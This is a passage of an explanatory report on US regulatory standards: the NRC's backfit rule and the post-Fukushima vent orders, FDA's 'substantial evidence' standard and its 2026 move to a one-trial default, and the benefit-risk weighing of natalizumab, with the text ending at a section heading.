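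On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three of its reactors melted. Those reactors had small General Electric Mark I containments. A containment is the structure around a reactor meant to hold in radioactive material. When it fills with steam and gas, operators may have to vent it to keep it from bursting. At Fukushima they struggled to open the vents. In an interview recounted by Power Magazine, Doug True, president of ERIN Engineering and Research, called this the major problem and said the delay led to hydrogen explosions.

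A year later, the NRC issued three orders to American plants, and in 2013 it replaced the one on vents with a stricter version. The agency's list gives the legal ground for each:

| Order | What it required | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| EA-12-049, March 2012 | Strategies and equipment for coping with natural disasters beyond those a plant was designed for | Adequate protection |
| EA-12-050, March 2012 | Reliable hardened vents, able to withstand high pressure, on Mark I and Mark II containments | Adequate protection |
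| EA-12-051, March 2012 | Instruments to monitor the water level in pools of spent fuel | Administrative exemption |
| EA-13-109, June 2013 | Vents that would also work after core damage | Substantial safety enhancement at a justified cost |

The NRC required the emergency equipment and the first vents on the ground of adequate protection, so owners could not object to the cost. The plants had complied with the agency's rules, but after Fukushima the agency decided that compliance was no longer enough.

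The NRC did not shut the plants down in the meantime. Its task force on the accident had found in 2011 that continued operation posed no imminent risk. One commissioner, in a published vote on the orders, supported giving owners until February 2013 just to submit their plans for the vents. A measure can therefore be legally necessary for adequate protection and still take years to install.

The fuel-pool order is harder to reconcile with the rule. The NRC called the instruments a significant safety enhancement, but relied on neither adequate protection nor the cost test. Instead, it in effect excused itself from its own rule through an "administrative exemption", which is not among the exceptions in section 50.109. It had done the same in 2009 for part of a rule on aircraft crashes. The NRC did not prepare a regulatory analysis, its usual study of costs and benefits, for any of the March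 2012 orders.

### The dispute over filtered vents

A vent protects the containment by letting gas out. If the reactor's fuel has already melted, that gas is radioactive. The NRC's staff therefore considered whether to require filters, and gave the Commission four options in November 2012, in a paper known as SECY-12-0157:

- keep the vents ordered in March, with no further requirements;
- upgrade the vents so that they would work during a severe accident, at about $2 million per plant;
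- add an engineered filter as well, at about $15 million per plant;
- set a standard for limiting releases and let owners decide how to meet it, using water sprays, existing pools, filters or a combination.

The options applied to 31 reactors at 20 sites, with an average of 25 years left on their licenses. Power Magazine reported other estimates of $30 million or more for the filter equipment.

The NRC staff's slides on the proposal compare costs and benefits per plant at two core damage frequencies. The higher frequency is twice the limit that the NRC uses with its safety goals.

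| | Upgraded vent without filter | Upgraded vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit at 2 × 10^-5 a year | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Net value at 2 × 10^-5 a year | −$1.1 million | −$14.5 million |
| Benefit at 2 × 10^-4 a year | $9.4 million | $16.5 million |
| Net value at 2 × 10^-4 a year | +$7.4 million | +$0.4 million |

At the higher frequency, the filtered vent's benefits barely exceed its cost. The filter alone would add about $14 million in cost and $7 million in benefit at that frequency, so on these figures the unfiltered vent is the better choice at both frequencies.

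The staff recommended filters anyway. They admitted that the quantified costs exceeded the benefits, but argued that factors they could not price made the filters worthwhile. A filter would make up for the barrier lost when operators opened the containment, and would work however the rest of the plant responded. Operators might also vent hydrogen earlier if they expected the release to be clean. The staff also said filters would offer "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*.

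The industry agreed that plants should limit the contamination of land. In the NRC's transcript of a January 2013 Commission briefing, the industry's representative focused on managing the accident itself. The industry had proposed combining vents with other measures to reduce releases, and the staff's simulations gave some support to this approach. In a simulated long loss of power, with neither venting nor water sprayed onto the core, about 1.3 percent of the reactor's cesium escaped within 48 hours. Without an added filter, venting alone reduced this to about 0.5 percent, and venting with a core spray reduced it to about 0.3 percent.

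In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters, according to *nrc commissioners vote down their staff recommendation* by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Ostendorff, Magwood and Apostolakis preferred to pursue filtering strategies through a rulemaking, while Svinicki voted against the filters. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's order. Common Dreams' *nuclear regulator majority vote disregards agency staff safety recommendation* (2013) quotes her calling the measure "a prudent and appropriate safety enhancement" within the NRC's existing framework.

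Svinicki had explained her doubts a year earlier. She thought so many things would have to go wrong before a plant needed a filter that it would never happen in the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* that she and her colleagues had all voted to require the vents, and that the same number of things had to go wrong before anyone opened a vent, filtered or not.

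That reply does not fully apply to the vents ordered in 2012. The NRC intended them mainly for use before core damage, to remove heat and keep the core from melting. A filter matters most after the fuel has begun to melt, which requires further failures. The argument is stronger against the vents the Commission ordered in June 2013, because those had to work after core damage.

The Commission imposed the 2013 vents under the ordinary cost test, although their quantified net value was also negative. The agency lists the shortfall as $50 million to $77 million for Mark I plants and $45 million to $100 million for Mark II plants. The NRC justified the vents by other benefits, including hydrogen control and several independent layers of protection, which were among the reasons the staff had given for filters. The Commission decided that these unquantified benefits outweighed a modest shortfall,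 but would not order filters on the same basis when the shortfall was much larger. The rule permits both decisions because it does not specify how much weight to give such benefits.

By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that the staff no longer recommended a filter requirement. As executive director for operations, he gave several reasons:

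- A more detailed analysis produced a lower core damage frequency for a long loss of power.
- Pumping in water from outside could keep molten fuel from breaching the containment. Owners already planned to do this to comply with the 2013 order.
- A filter would not help if radioactive material escaped by another route.
- An individual's risk of fatal cancer from these accidents was already less than a tenth of the level in the NRC's safety goals.

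The last of these was decisive because it meant that filters could not meet the NRC's threshold of a "substantial" increase in safety. The results met the goals even when the staff modeled an accident in which nobody evacuated and people sheltered in place. Their analysis did not include sabotage or terrorism.

Satorius acknowledged that filters did better on measures the safety goals leave out, such as the area of land that would become uninhabitable for a long time. Evacuation can save people's lives but not their homes, so a test based on individual deaths will undervalue a device whose main advantage is keeping land clean.

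The staff still planned a rule to write the 2013 vent requirements and the added water into the NRC's regulations. In August 2015 the Commission told them to stop, according to an agency summary reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire as *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (2017). The vote was 3–1, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting. In a statement reposted by Three Mile Island Alert as *Markey* (2015), Senator Edward Markey objected that the NRC would not even ask for public comment on filters. The 2013 order remained in force.

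### Stability and old levels of safety

Critics can point to the filters as evidence that the backfit rule keeps plants at the level of safety they had when the NRC licensed them. According to Satorius, most countries were requiring external filters on the majority of their nuclear plants. The staff's slides show that, of 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, 13 had working filters and the owners of 25 more had committed to them. Those countries generally thought it enough that filters would reduce the harm from a severe accident. The NRC multiplied that reduction by the small chance of such an accident, which left almost no benefit.

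The calculation also makes an improvement harder to justify at an older plant, even if the older design needs it more, because the plant has fewer years left to benefit. In the invented example, the fix brings $208,000 in benefits each year, which adds up to $6.24 million over 30 years but only about $2.1 million over ten.

On the other side, owners invest billions of dollars in a plant based on what the NRC approves. If the agency's staff could add requirements whenever their views changed, owners could not predict the cost of running a plant. In draft guidance, the NRC says that a formal review before each backfit "ensures discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of the agency's and owners' resources. The review can also protect safety, because new equipment can interfere with existing systems and distract workers from more serious hazards.

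The record since 1988 does not support the strongest version of the charge, because the backfit rule has not stopped a Commission that wanted to act. In March 2012, the Commission imposed two major requirements without regard to cost. In 2009, it adopted security rules with estimated costs of $590 million to $857 million. It classified part of those rules as an enhancement whose cost was justified, although the staff had not put a dollar figure on the benefits.

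The criticism is more convincing for rare accidents with very large consequences. Once a plant meets the safety goals, the staff are unlikely to be able to show quantitatively that any further measure is "substantial". They must then persuade the commissioners to rely on benefits that have no dollar value assigned or to raise the level of adequate protection. The commissioners did both, but only in response to the Fukushima disaster.

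### Proposed limits on design changes

Section 50.109 was last amended in July 2024, according to the eCFR as of mid-July 2026. The main change under way is to related rules for plants that use a certified design. The NRC approves such a design once, through a rule, and any number of plants can then use it without reopening questions the agency has settled.

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction is underway. In response, the agency's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would delete "increased standardization" from the seven grounds on which the NRC may change a certified design. The NRC could then no longer require a change solely to keep plants of the same design alike. It could still require one for other reasons, including compliance, adequate protection,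 or a substantial improvement at a justified cost.

This is a modest limit on the agency. The proposal would even remove one obstacle to NRC orders. Before ordering a change at a single plant on certain grounds, the Commission must currently consider whether special circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making that plant different from the others. The proposal would drop this comparison but still require special circumstances.

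Owners would gain more from the proposal's provisions on changes they want to make themselves. The NRC cites the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where the owner had to seek approval for changes with little importance to safety. Under the proposal, an owner could depart from some of the most tightly controlled design descriptions without approval if the change met a set of safety criteria. Changes to the inspections and tests that a plant must pass before startup would still need a license amendment, but the owner would no longer have to request a separate exemption as well.

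The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Its list of major provisions does not include a change to section 50.109. The public could comment until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

Under another part of the package, renewed licenses could run for up to 40 years instead of 20, POWER Magazine reported. This could make some backfits easier to justify, because a plant with more years left has more time to benefit from a safety improvement, although discounting reduces the value of benefits in later years.

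The backfit rule will also affect how easily a later Commission could reverse the current relaxation of NRC regulations. The rule restricts the agency when it adds requirements for owners, but does not demand the same justification when it relaxes them. Restoring a dropped requirement at existing plants would generally count as a new backfit, so the agency would have to show that adequate protection depends on the requirement, or that it would substantially increase safety at a justified cost.

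## How many trials make "substantial evidence" that a drug works

The NRC judges reactors largely by calculation, because severe accidents are too rare to study by experiment. Drug makers can test their products on patients, and since 1962 Congress has required them to prove through such tests that a drug works. Congress called this proof "substantial evidence" and has added only one sentence to the definition, in 1997. FDA, meanwhile, has gone from expecting at least two convincing trials to treating one as the norm.

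### The 1962 amendments and the *Hynson* case

The 1938 act required makers to show only that their drugs were safe. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness after two years of hearings on misleading claims and high drug prices, according to FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998). The definition of "substantial evidence" refers to "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but does not say how many. FDA concluded that Congress generally intended at least two, each convincing on its own. It relied on the plural "investigations" and on a Senate report that said the phrase covered the "quantum" of evidence as well as its quality.

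The statute's plural wording alone would be weak support for requiring two trials, because under a general rule at the start of the U.S. Code, plural words include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. The requirement was therefore FDA's interpretation from the beginning, although a reasonable one.

The amendments also applied to drugs that FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Expert panels convened by the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 4,000 of them, and FDA began withdrawing approval where it found no adequate proof that a drug worked. Some manufacturers responded with doctors' testimonials and uncontrolled studies. In 1970 FDA issued regulations that defined an adequate and well-controlled study, and it refused a hearing to manufacturers who offered no study that met the definition.

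The Supreme Court upheld these regulations in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). Hynson made Lutrexin, which doctors used for premature labor and other conditions, and FDA had moved to withdraw the drug's approval without a hearing. The Court found that Congress had meant to exclude doctors' mere belief in a drug as evidence, and that FDA could turn the statute's general phrase into specific requirements. If a maker's evidence plainly failed those requirements, a hearing would serve no purpose. Hynson still won a hearing, because the Court thought its submission raised a genuine question.

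In *Hynson*, the Court settled what kind of evidence FDA may reject. It did not decide how many good trials a maker needs, so FDA kept its discretion over the number.

### What makes a trial adequate and well-controlled

The definition is now in section 314.126 of FDA's regulations. The purpose of a trial, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, is to "distinguish the effect of a drug from other influences". Patients may recover on their own, feel better because they expect to, or have doctors who see the improvement they hope for. The regulation lists features that guard against these errors:

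- The researchers state the trial's aims and methods of analysis in a written plan.
- They compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo.
- They choose participants who actually have the disease.
- They assign participants to groups in a way that limits bias, usually at random.
- They take steps to limit bias among patients, observers and analysts. Blinding, which hides who is taking the drug, is the most common.
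- They measure patients' responses by well-defined and reliable methods.
- They analyze the results by methods suited to assessing the drug's effect.

The regulation allows researchers to compare a drug with a placebo, another dose, no treatment, an existing treatment, or the past course of the disease in other patients, which FDA calls a historical control. These comparisons vary in strength. If a new drug does about as well as an existing one, both may have worked in that trial, or neither may have. With a historical control, the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care.

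FDA may decide that a soundly designed trial was not well-controlled in practice, even if the researchers used a placebo and assigned patients at random. Its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) gives the example of a trial in which the drug's effects reveal to many patients that they are taking it. If the trial measures how far people can walk in six minutes, those patients may simply try harder.

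FDA also requires the effect to be clinically meaningful, that is, large and important enough to matter to patients, although the statute does not mention this. In a big enough trial, a drug could lower blood pressure by a statistically convincing amount that is still too small to help anyone. A similarly small reduction in deaths might be worthwhile.

### The arithmetic of a second trial

Researchers usually count a trial as a success if a useless drug would produce a result at least as favorable less than 2.5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided significance level of 0.025. By chance, then, a useless drug passes 1 trial in 40. Its chance of passing two independent trials is

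1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600.

Requiring a second trial also blocks some drugs that work. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If each trial has 90 percent power, a drug with an effect of that size has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both.

Whether a second trial is worthwhile depends on how many of the tested drugs work, as an invented group of 1,000 drugs illustrates:

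| | If 100 of the 1,000 drugs work | If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 90 | 450 |
| Useless drugs that pass one trial | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Working drugs that pass two trials | 81 | 405 |
| Useless drugs that pass two trials | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If only 100 of the drugs work, one in five of those that pass a single trial is ineffective. A second trial removes about 22 ineffective drugs but also rejects nine that work. If 500 work, it removes about 12 ineffective drugs and rejects 45 that work. The case for a second trial is therefore strongest when scientists have little reason to expect a drug to work.

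One large trial can protect against chance results as well as two separate trials. If it had as many patients as the two combined and used a significance level of 1 in 1,600, it would let through no more ineffective drugs, and a drug that works would pass about 91 percent of the time instead of 81 percent.

A separate trial can expose errors that adding patients to the first trial would not correct. In 1998 FDA listed such errors as hidden bias, results that depend on a particular clinic or investigator and, rarely, fraud. It thought trials of different designs could be more convincing than exact repeats, which might share the same flaw. If a shared flaw gave a useless drug an even chance of passing each trial, the drug would pass both one time in four if the results were independent, and more often if they were positively correlated.

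The figure of 1 in 1,600 also assumes that the maker ran only two trials. If it ran five on a useless drug, it would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one success and a 0.6 percent chance of at least two. FDA therefore has to look at the failures too. It said in 1998 that one favorable study among several similar failures would not be persuasive without a strong reason to discount the failures.

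### One trial and confirmatory evidence

Even before 1997, FDA sometimes approved a drug on one trial. It generally did so when a large, excellent trial at several sites showed an important benefit, such as longer survival, and a second trial would have been hard to justify ethically. For example, once researchers know that a drug prevents deaths after a heart attack, they cannot easily justify giving half of a new group a placebo.

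In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress amended section 505(d) to say that FDA "may" accept "data from one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence if it finds them sufficient. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, except to say that a maker could obtain it before or after the trial. FDA regarded the amendment as confirming its existing interpretation and continued to describe more than one trial as the usual requirement.

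In *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), an earlier draft of the June 2026 guidance, FDA still read the law as "generally requiring at least two" trials. It also said that one large trial at many sites could count, scientifically and legally, as several trials. On that view, a sufficiently strong trial needed no confirmatory evidence.

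Meanwhile, single-trial approvals became common. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that about 81 percent of new drug approvals in 1995–1997 were supported by at least two pivotal trials, the ones on which approval mainly rests, but only about 53 percent were in 2015–2017. Roughly half of the drugs approved in 2025 had one large late-stage (phase 3) study, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

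*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 onward, the most common number of studies per approval was one. Kaplan was concerned about the strength of the evidence for safety and effectiveness. His figures are not directly comparable with counts of pivotal trials, but they show a similar pattern.

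Some of this change occurred because more makers now seek approval for treatments for rare diseases or narrow groups of cancer patients, where a second large trial may be impractical. A fall in the number of trials does not by itself prove that FDA has approved more ineffective drugs.

FDA published some counterevidence in January 2017, describing 22 cases since 1999 in which a drug, vaccine or device looked promising in phase 2, the smaller trials that come before phase 3, but disappointed in phase 3. In 14 cases phase 3 did not confirm that the product worked, in one it did not confirm that it was safe, and in seven it confirmed neither. FDA selected these cases as illustrations, so they do not provide a failure rate, but they show that a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results do not always predict whether patients will benefit.

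### Aducanumab and the choice of what to prove

FDA had to decide what to do when two trials disagreed about aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two phase 3 trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,600 people in each. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

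In later data, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but did slightly worse than those on placebo in ENGAGE. Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. That was possible, but Biogen had arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. In November 2020 FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

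FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 by a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route lets a maker rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that does not itself show how patients feel or function or how long they live. FDA must judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and it can require the maker to verify that benefit afterward. The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid, which the drug had clearly reduced in both trials.

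FDA maintains that accelerated approval also requires substantial evidence, but the evidence has to establish an effect on the surrogate. Aducanumab's two trials had conflicting results on whether the drug slowed patients' decline, but both showed that it removed plaque, the surrogate. FDA could therefore find substantial evidence in the same two trials by changing which effect they had to prove. It was doubtful that removing plaque would slow decline, but the law required only that a benefit be reasonably likely.

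Three advisers resigned in protest. Medicare largely limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced it was abandoning the drug. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, did modestly slow decline in a trial of about 1,800 people, and FDA gave it traditional approval in 2023. That result lends some support to the surrogate and to the theory behind aducanumab, but it does not explain why aducanumab's own trials disagreed.

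### The one-trial default of 2026

*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, February 2026) announced that FDA would normally require one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its center for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies.

Prasad and Makary accepted the statistical argument for two trials, which they said reduce false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they thought it applied mainly when companies tested inert substances without knowing how these affected the body. Scientists can now often establish how a drug works, check that it reaches its target and follow the resulting biochemical changes. In effect, Prasad and Makary were arguing that modern drugs are more like the group in which 500 of 1,000 work.

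They also expected savings because, by their account, a single pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and may take years. Lower costs would bring drugs to market sooner and weaken one of the industry's arguments for high prices.

The new default matters most for common diseases, because FDA already accepted one trial for many rare diseases and cancers. As Arnold & Porter pointed out, FDA reviewers would now have to justify asking for another trial, whereas companies used to have to persuade the agency that one was enough.

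FDA turned the policy into a draft guidance in June. FDA describes two ways for a maker to rely on one trial:

- An ordinary adequate and well-controlled trial may be enough if the maker also has strong confirmatory evidence. FDA generally expects this to come from well-controlled trials in a related disease or of a related drug. If a cancer drug has already worked in patients for whom other treatments had failed, for example, that trial could support a new one in patients with the same cancer who have not yet had treatment.
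- If no such evidence is available, a "highly persuasive" trial may be enough with information from early-phase studies. The trial should cover a broad population at several sites and usually measure something as serious as death or irreversible harm. The results should also hold up across other endpoints and important groups of patients, with few missing data.

FDA may require a significance level stricter than 0.025 for a single trial when scientists poorly understand the disease and how the drug acts on it, because 0.025 may then let through too many false positives. It may accept a looser level for some serious or rare diseases, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug could do more harm than accepting extra uncertainty.

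FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first left out older patients who would take the drug, or was too small to show whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Even then, the company may propose a different single trial that fixes the problem.

The June draft is stricter than the 2019 version on one point. FDA says in its notice announcing the draft that it removed the idea that one trial could legally equal two. Any maker relying on a single trial must supply confirmatory evidence, as the 1997 sentence requires. This may make little practical difference, because a company normally has early-phase results before it begins a large trial, and FDA expects that those results may be sufficient confirmation if the large trial is highly persuasive.

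### Objections to a single trial

Prasad and Makary expected critics to say that FDA was lowering its standards and would let ineffective or harmful drugs onto the market. They replied that FDA had approved such drugs even when it required two trials. They also argued that two or more badly designed trials can all give misleading results, and that reviewers can scrutinize a single trial more closely.

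The point about design is correct, but it doesn't count against a second good trial, because FDA can insist on a proper control group and a meaningful endpoint in both. Closer scrutiny of one trial also cannot reveal everything a second might. Reviewers can find missing data or a poor choice of control, but a chance result can look exactly like a real effect, and FDA warned in its 1998 guidance that some biases go undetected.

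Their best example, imatinib, has similar limits. FDA approved this leukemia drug in 2001 based on blood counts, and its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. Few people would demand a second trial of such a drug, and FDA did not need a new policy to approve it. Drugs with modest effects on common conditions are harder to judge, because a small bias or a lucky result could account for the whole apparent benefit.

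Prasad and Makary allow for these cases, saying FDA may require more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, or when the outcome is short-term, changeable or a surrogate. Read broadly, those exceptions could cover many drugs for pain or depression. The policy's effect on the quality of evidence will depend on how often reviewers use the exceptions and how much weight reviewers give to the kind of early results that did not hold up in FDA's 22 cases.

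Aducanumab also complicates the argument from biology. Its makers knew the drug's target and showed that the drug reached it, yet one of its two trials, ENGAGE, found no benefit to patients. With that trial alone, Biogen would probably have had no case for a clinical benefit. If Biogen had run only the other trial, EMERGE, FDA would have seen a favorable result with a coherent biological explanation.

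### Plausible mechanisms and very small groups

For some genetic diseases, even one conventional trial is impossible because only a handful of people have the same mutation. On February 23, 2026, FDA issued a separate draft guidance on treatments designed for such patients, mainly gene editing and drugs that act on RNA. Arnold & Porter set out its five elements:

1. Scientists have identified the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
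2. The treatment targets that abnormality or a closely connected biological process.
3. Researchers know how the disease develops without treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
5. Patients' outcomes, or the course of their disease, improve.

The untreated course of the disease can replace a control group, and the first study in humans can also be the pivotal one. Suppose an enzyme defect gives almost every affected child a medical crisis each month. If three treated children have none for a year, the treatment is a much more likely explanation than luck. The same result would be much weaker evidence if the disease often went years without causing a crisis.

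FDA still requires one adequate and well-controlled investigation and confirmatory evidence for these treatments under the existing legal standard, and its regulation has recognized historical controls since 1970. The agency expects to require more data after approval, because so few patients will have taken the treatment beforehand. It also allows makers of treatments for more common diseases to use this reasoning.

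### The position in December 2026

The June guidance would make the one-trial policy more formal, but in late August FDA still listed it as a draft, marked "Not for implementation". Comments were due by September 22, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). FDA plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance, which describes more than one trial as the usual requirement, only after it finalizes the new one.

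Companies are already adjusting. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 3 column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, treats one trial as FDA's current standard and advises drugmakers on how to plan their supplies for it.

A company that runs only one trial still takes a legal risk. The sentence Congress added to the statute in 1997 provides that FDA "may" accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, so the company has no automatic right to approval on that basis. If a later commissioner went back to requiring two trials, *Hynson* would support the agency's power to insist on strong proof.

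Courts have fewer chances to decide whether FDA has asked for too little evidence, because an applicant has no reason to appeal an easy approval. Others can sue under general administrative law, but only if they can show that the approval injured them. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to FDA's relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who sued could not show such an injury. The number of trials needed for substantial evidence will therefore probably depend mainly on FDA policy, unless Congress specifies one.

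## A multiple sclerosis drug and the weighing of benefit against risk

To approve a drug, FDA must find that it is safe as well as effective. Because every drug can have adverse effects, FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) interprets "safe" to mean that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Whether they do depends on who will take the drug and why. A drug that damages patients' immune systems may be safe enough for treating leukemia but not headaches.

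### Laetrile and the meaning of "safe"

The Supreme Court accepted this relative meaning in 1979, in a case about Laetrile, a name for several substances related to a compound in fruit kernels. Terminally ill cancer patients had sued to stop the government from blocking its shipment. FDA had found no adequate, well-controlled studies showing that Laetrile was safe or effective. The federal appeals court nevertheless sided with the patients, holding that the safety and effectiveness requirements had "no reasonable application" to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

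In *United States v. Rutherford*, Justice Marshall (1979) rejected that view for a unanimous Court. He wrote that hardly any drug is completely safe for everyone, so FDA usually judges a drug's safety by whether the expected benefit to patients "justifies the risk entailed by its use". A drug is unsafe for the dying, as for anyone else, if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure.

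On this reading, even a harmless substance can be unsafe, because a patient who takes it instead of an effective cancer treatment may die. Doctors often cannot tell which patients are terminal until after they have died, so an exemption for the terminally ill would have included some people whom ordinary treatment could have helped. Marshall also cited a 1962 Senate report, which recorded that the FDA already considered a drug's effectiveness when judging its safety for life-threatening disease.

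Marshall was interpreting the Act's definition of a "new drug", not the grounds for refusal in section 505(d), and he was describing FDA's practice rather than setting a formula. The Court therefore endorsed comparing benefit with risk but did not say how to do it. It did settle that patients' willingness to take a risk does not exempt a drug from FDA's review, although they may still receive unapproved drugs in authorized trials.

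### The four parts of the assessment

In 2012 Congress told FDA to adopt a structured framework for this comparison, partly to make its decisions more consistent. The framework that FDA uses has four parts:

- **The condition.** Reviewers consider how severe the disease is, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to patients.
- **Current treatments.** They ask how well existing treatments work, what harm these do and which patients they fail.
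- **Benefit.** They assess how large, certain and lasting the drug's effect is, and whether it matters to patients.
- **Risk and risk management.** They assess how severe, likely and reversible the harms are, and whether warnings, monitoring or limits on use can reduce them.

For each part, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion. FDA is likely to accept more risk for a serious disease without good treatments, and less for a preventive drug that healthy people would take.

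FDA makes this judgment for the intended patients as a group. It may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, if the drug would do more harm than good overall and nobody can identify the patients it would help. If doctors can identify them, FDA may approve the drug for that narrower group.

### Natalizumab's approval and suspension

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, illustrates how FDA weighs benefit against risk, although the agency decided the case before it had a formal framework for doing so. The drug treats multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that affected about 300,000 Americans in the mid-2000s. Most patients initially have attacks of symptoms, called relapses, and then partly recover. Many later decline steadily. The standard treatments were injections that reduced relapses by about 30 percent, according to FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple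 Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers.

Natalizumab is an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It may work by keeping inflammatory white blood cells from leaving the blood vessels and entering the brain and spinal cord.

Natalizumab is an antibody and therefore a biologic, which FDA licenses under section 351 of the Public Health Service Act. That section requires a product to be "safe, pure, and potent". This wording differs from the standard for other drugs, but it has little effect on how FDA weighs benefit and risk, because FDA has long interpreted potency to include effectiveness, generally expects the same "substantial evidence", and uses the same four-part framework. The maker must also meet the Act's requirements for keeping the product safe, pure and potent.

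FDA approved natalizumab on November 23, 2004, under the accelerated approval rules for biologics. In a trial of the drug alone, patients had 0.25 relapses a year, compared with 0.74 on placebo. FDA accepted this one-year result as a surrogate for a benefit at two years and required the makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, to finish their two-year trials.

By then about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken natalizumab for at least a year, and none had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the infection that led to the drug's suspension (FDA 2005, public advisory). The JC virus causes PML. At least half of adults carry the virus without symptoms, but in patients with weakened immune defenses it can destroy the cells that insulate nerve fibers in the brain. PML usually kills or severely disables the patient.

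In February 2005 Biogen reported two cases, one of them fatal, in patients who had taken natalizumab with an interferon, one of the standard treatments. The company suspended sales on February 28, after about 7,000 people had received the drug commercially, and FDA halted the trials. Biogen then reviewed its trial patients and found a third case, also fatal, in a patient with Crohn's disease who had taken several drugs that affect the immune system.

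The earlier absence of cases had been weak evidence of safety. If each patient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing PML, the chance of seeing no cases among 1,100 patients would be

(1 − 0.001)^1,100 ≈ 0.33,

or one in three. A trial large enough to prove a benefit that many patients experience can easily miss a harm this rare.

### Counting events per 1,000 patients

Apatoff reported in *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* that the safety review put the risk of PML at roughly 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. The benefits became clearer when Biogen submitted its two-year results. In the main trial, 627 patients received natalizumab and 315 received placebo. Patients on natalizumab averaged 0.248 relapses a year, compared with 0.761 for those on placebo. Disability progressed in 17 percent of patients on natalizumab and 29 percent of those on placebo.

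The table converts these results into expected events among 1,000 patients. The row on serious infections uses the first-year results of the same trial.

| Event | Period | Without natalizumab | With natalizumab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses | Two years | 1,522 | 496 | 1,026 fewer |
| Patients whose disability progressed | Two years | 290 | 170 | 120 fewer |
| Patients with serious infections | One year | 13 | 21 | 8 more |
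| Patients with PML | About 18 months | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 more |

At a rate of 0.761 relapses a year, 1,000 patients would have 1,522 relapses over two years. This total can exceed the number of patients because one person may have several relapses. The drug spared about 120 people a worsening of their disability for each case of PML.

That ratio is very uncertain because the infection risk was estimated from only three cases. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 from three cases implies about 3,000 patients, which gives a standard 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Across that range, the drug might have spared between about 40 and about 600 people a worsening for each infection. All three infected patients had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so applying the estimate to natalizumab alone required a scientific judgment that the trials could not confirm.

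Weighing one probable death or severe brain injury against 120 patients whose disability does not progress and about 1,000 prevented relapses requires a value judgment. Better data would give a more precise ratio of harm to benefit, but would not establish what ratio is acceptable. A patient who is quickly losing the ability to walk may accept a much worse ratio than a patient with a mild form of the disease.

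### The committee's vote and the restricted return

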